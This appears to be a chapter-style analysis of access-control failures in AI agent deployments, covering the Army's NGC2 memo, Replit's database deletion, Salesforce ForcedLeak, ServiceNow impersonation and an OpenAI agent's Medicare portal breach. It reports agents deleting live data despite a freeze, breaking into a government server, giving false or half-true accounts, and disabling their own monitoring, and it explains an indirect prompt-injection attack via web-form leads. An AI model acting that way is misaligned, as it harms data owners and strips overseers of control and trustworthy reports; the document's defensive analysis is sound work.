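Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

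Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the platform did not log what they did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. Chiulli saw signs of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

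The open access was a policy failure, because anyone with a valid login could see everything. Without a log, nobody could establish whether anyone had misused the data, and adding a log later would not recover that history. The unassessed applications also created a risk of coverage failure, since an intruder who took one over might reach data without passing the checks on users.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities were found in its own platform. It also said the team had dealt with the test findings before using the system in the field, according to GuruFocus. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said many problems took only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities, as Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir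 battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

Palantir's reply and the memo can both be accurate. A platform can have sound code and still let every user open every record if its builders have not restricted access, and Palantir's permission design leaves many of those choices to them. A typed layer could have prevented open access to the data held inside it, but only after someone had labelled that data and written access conditions based on clearance and role.

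Labelling data can take much longer than patching code. At a conference the following month, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described attribute-based access control as a goal for the Army, according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He also asked how the Army should tag its data to protect it.

The Army has since expanded the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry for the platform's common data layer (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). III Armored Corps was receiving the system by September (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

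NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that each application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. In a recent test, monitoring tools quarantined an application behaving unusually. These measures deal with flawed or compromised applications, but they would not stop a soldier with a valid login from opening a file that the access rules had failed to restrict.

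### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a freeze on changes. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports.

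The freeze existed only in the conversation. The agent still had access to the live database, and no software checked its commands against the freeze, so this was a coverage failure. Redpanda's researchers later measured the same weakness and found that written rules only slightly reduced forbidden changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible".

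A typed layer could have enforced the freeze. Each action that changes data could have included a condition that fails while a freeze setting is on, provided the agent could not change that setting. The builder could also have left out any action that deletes records in bulk. But the agent's job was to write software, and a fixed list of business actions would have prevented much of that work.

Replit separated development databases from live ones and improved *rollback*, which returns a project to an earlier state, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Separation is simpler than an ontology and still applies least privilege, because an agent working on a development copy cannot damage the live data from there. The risk then comes when someone deploys the agent's code, since a faulty program can also delete live records and runs with whatever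 access the application has.

The agent's output stated that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Replit had backups and recovered the data. Before the deletion, Lemkin had asked the agent to write an apology for earlier problems, and he said that the apology contained lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature at the time. According to the same documentation, a rollback also discards the agent's conversation. A user who restored the database immediately could therefore erase the best evidence of what the agent had done, unless they or Replit had kept a copy elsewhere.

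### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Replit's agent worked on a database with few controls. Salesforce, by contrast, keeps customer records as typed objects with permissions, and companies use its Agentforce platform to run agents on those records. In 2025 the security company Noma found that an outsider could use such an agent to steal customer data. The flaw, which Noma named ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

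The attack was an indirect prompt injection that used a *lead*, the record of a possible customer. Companies often create leads from web forms that anyone can fill in. An agent that read planted instructions in a lead could follow them and send customer data to an outside web address. Typed checks on the records would not have caught this, because the planted text was valid content for a text field and the agent had permission to read the data it leaked.

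Salesforce made its repairs at the point where data left. It began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output and regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The lack of enforcement was a coverage failure. The expired domain is better described as a policy failure, because a list of trusted addresses protects data only while trustworthy people control every address on it, and anyone can register an expired domain.

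Submission criteria would not have prevented the leak, because the agent didn't need to change any record. A layer that tracks data, such as ChainCaps, could have prevented it. ChainCaps could have given customer data a budget that excluded outside websites, and would then have blocked the request if its manifests described the route correctly. It would have failed if someone had included the expired domain in the budget. DelegateGuard often failed in a similar way when a grant included one unnecessary web address.

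The repairs were in place by September 8, 2025, and the flaw became public on September 25, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce said the list of trusted addresses protects data "after a successful prompt injection". An agent may therefore still follow a planted instruction. If it has permission to edit records, it could do damage inside Salesforce without contacting an outside address.

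A company checking whether it had been attacked would have to start with its leads. The Hacker News relays advice to search existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. Salesforce's log can label a request as an "Agent Action", but a web address in an agent's reply might not count as an action, so an audit of actions alone could miss the leak.

### Impersonation in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software manages IT requests and other office work, and companies can let AI agents do some of that work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that an outsider could impersonate an employee in a conversation with ServiceNow's chatbot using only the employee's email address, without logging in. The outsider could then trigger agent actions as that employee, even if the employee was an administrator, according to Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets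 hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*.

This was an identity failure, and the permission layer could work as intended while it happened. ServiceNow said in its advisory that an attacker could perform any operation "that the impersonated user is entitled to perform" (The Hacker News, 2026). An action restricted to administrators would accept a request from an attacker impersonating an administrator, just as Palantir's group condition accepts any request that carries a flight controller's token. Conditions on the records would still apply, but an administrator may have permission to change those too.

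Some of the designs in earlier sections would have limited the damage. If an agent has narrower permissions than its user, an impersonator gets only the permissions the two share. Agentic Redux checks the state that a change would produce, whoever proposed it. A rule requiring a second person to approve every new administrator account would therefore also constrain an impersonator who had stolen only one identity.

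Asking for confirmation in the same conversation would not help, because the attacker would answer. The question would have to reach the real employee another way, such as on a phone the company had already registered.

A request from an attacker impersonating an employee also leaves a misleading log. A typed log entry could correctly list the action, the record affected and the time, but name the employee, who had nothing to do with it. An investigator might notice that the employee had not logged in that day, but only by comparing the entry with login records from another part of the system. A transcript of the conversation would show what the attacker asked for, but under the same false name.

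ServiceNow patched most of its hosted systems on October 30, 2025, and gave the patches to partners and self-hosting customers. It had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public entry for the vulnerability, is dated January 12, 2026, and lists affected versions of both the agent application and the interface to the chatbot. Self-hosting customers stay exposed until they install the update, even if they have designed their agents' permissions carefully.

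### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Salesforce's and ServiceNow's customers had at least chosen to connect agents to their data. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, although the portal's owner had no part in running the agent. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

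OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. The agent had not used a private account or password. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the agent reached four government systems. An earlier report, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), described the other three as potentially compromised.

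OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the breach, but it did not find the activity until mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It emailed a public Services Australia inbox on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Staff read the email the next day and told the national cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, on September 15. They first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government.

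A detailed log does little good if nobody examines it for two months. The operator's log was especially important here because the agent had used no account, so the agency had no user name to search for. Such a log also needs protection from the agents it covers. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

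After the breach became public, OpenAI said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. Australia's government began looking into whether the access had broken the law. Faster notice would help future victims respond but would not prevent an agent from gaining access.

Services Australia could have reduced the risk with a typed interface on its own server. If the portal accepted only a year and a report name from a fixed list, a request would have no place for an instruction. This would work whether the caller was a human or an AI, and the agency would not need to know which. A fault in the software behind the interface, such as the program that reads the year, could still allow an attack.

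For OpenAI this was a coverage failure, because an ontology of its own systems would not include a server in Australia, and so its action types and conditions would not apply there. Cutting the agent off from the internet would have prevented the breach, but also much of the research. A list of approved websites would be less restrictive, but for a health research task it would probably include a public page of health statistics. The agent could then have sent its harmful request to an approved address, much as a permitted payment tool can pay the wrong account.

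OpenAI's software would need a description of what the portal accepts to tell a request for statistics from an attempt to run commands. Redpanda's proxy gets this information from a connector that someone writes for each business system. A company can write connectors for the dozen or so systems its agents use every day, but it could hardly write one for every website a research agent might visit. It could instead let agents read pages freely and hold any request that submits data to an unfamiliar site until a person or another program approves it. That would interrupt many harmless searches, and the reviewer would have to recognise an attack on a system they had never seen.
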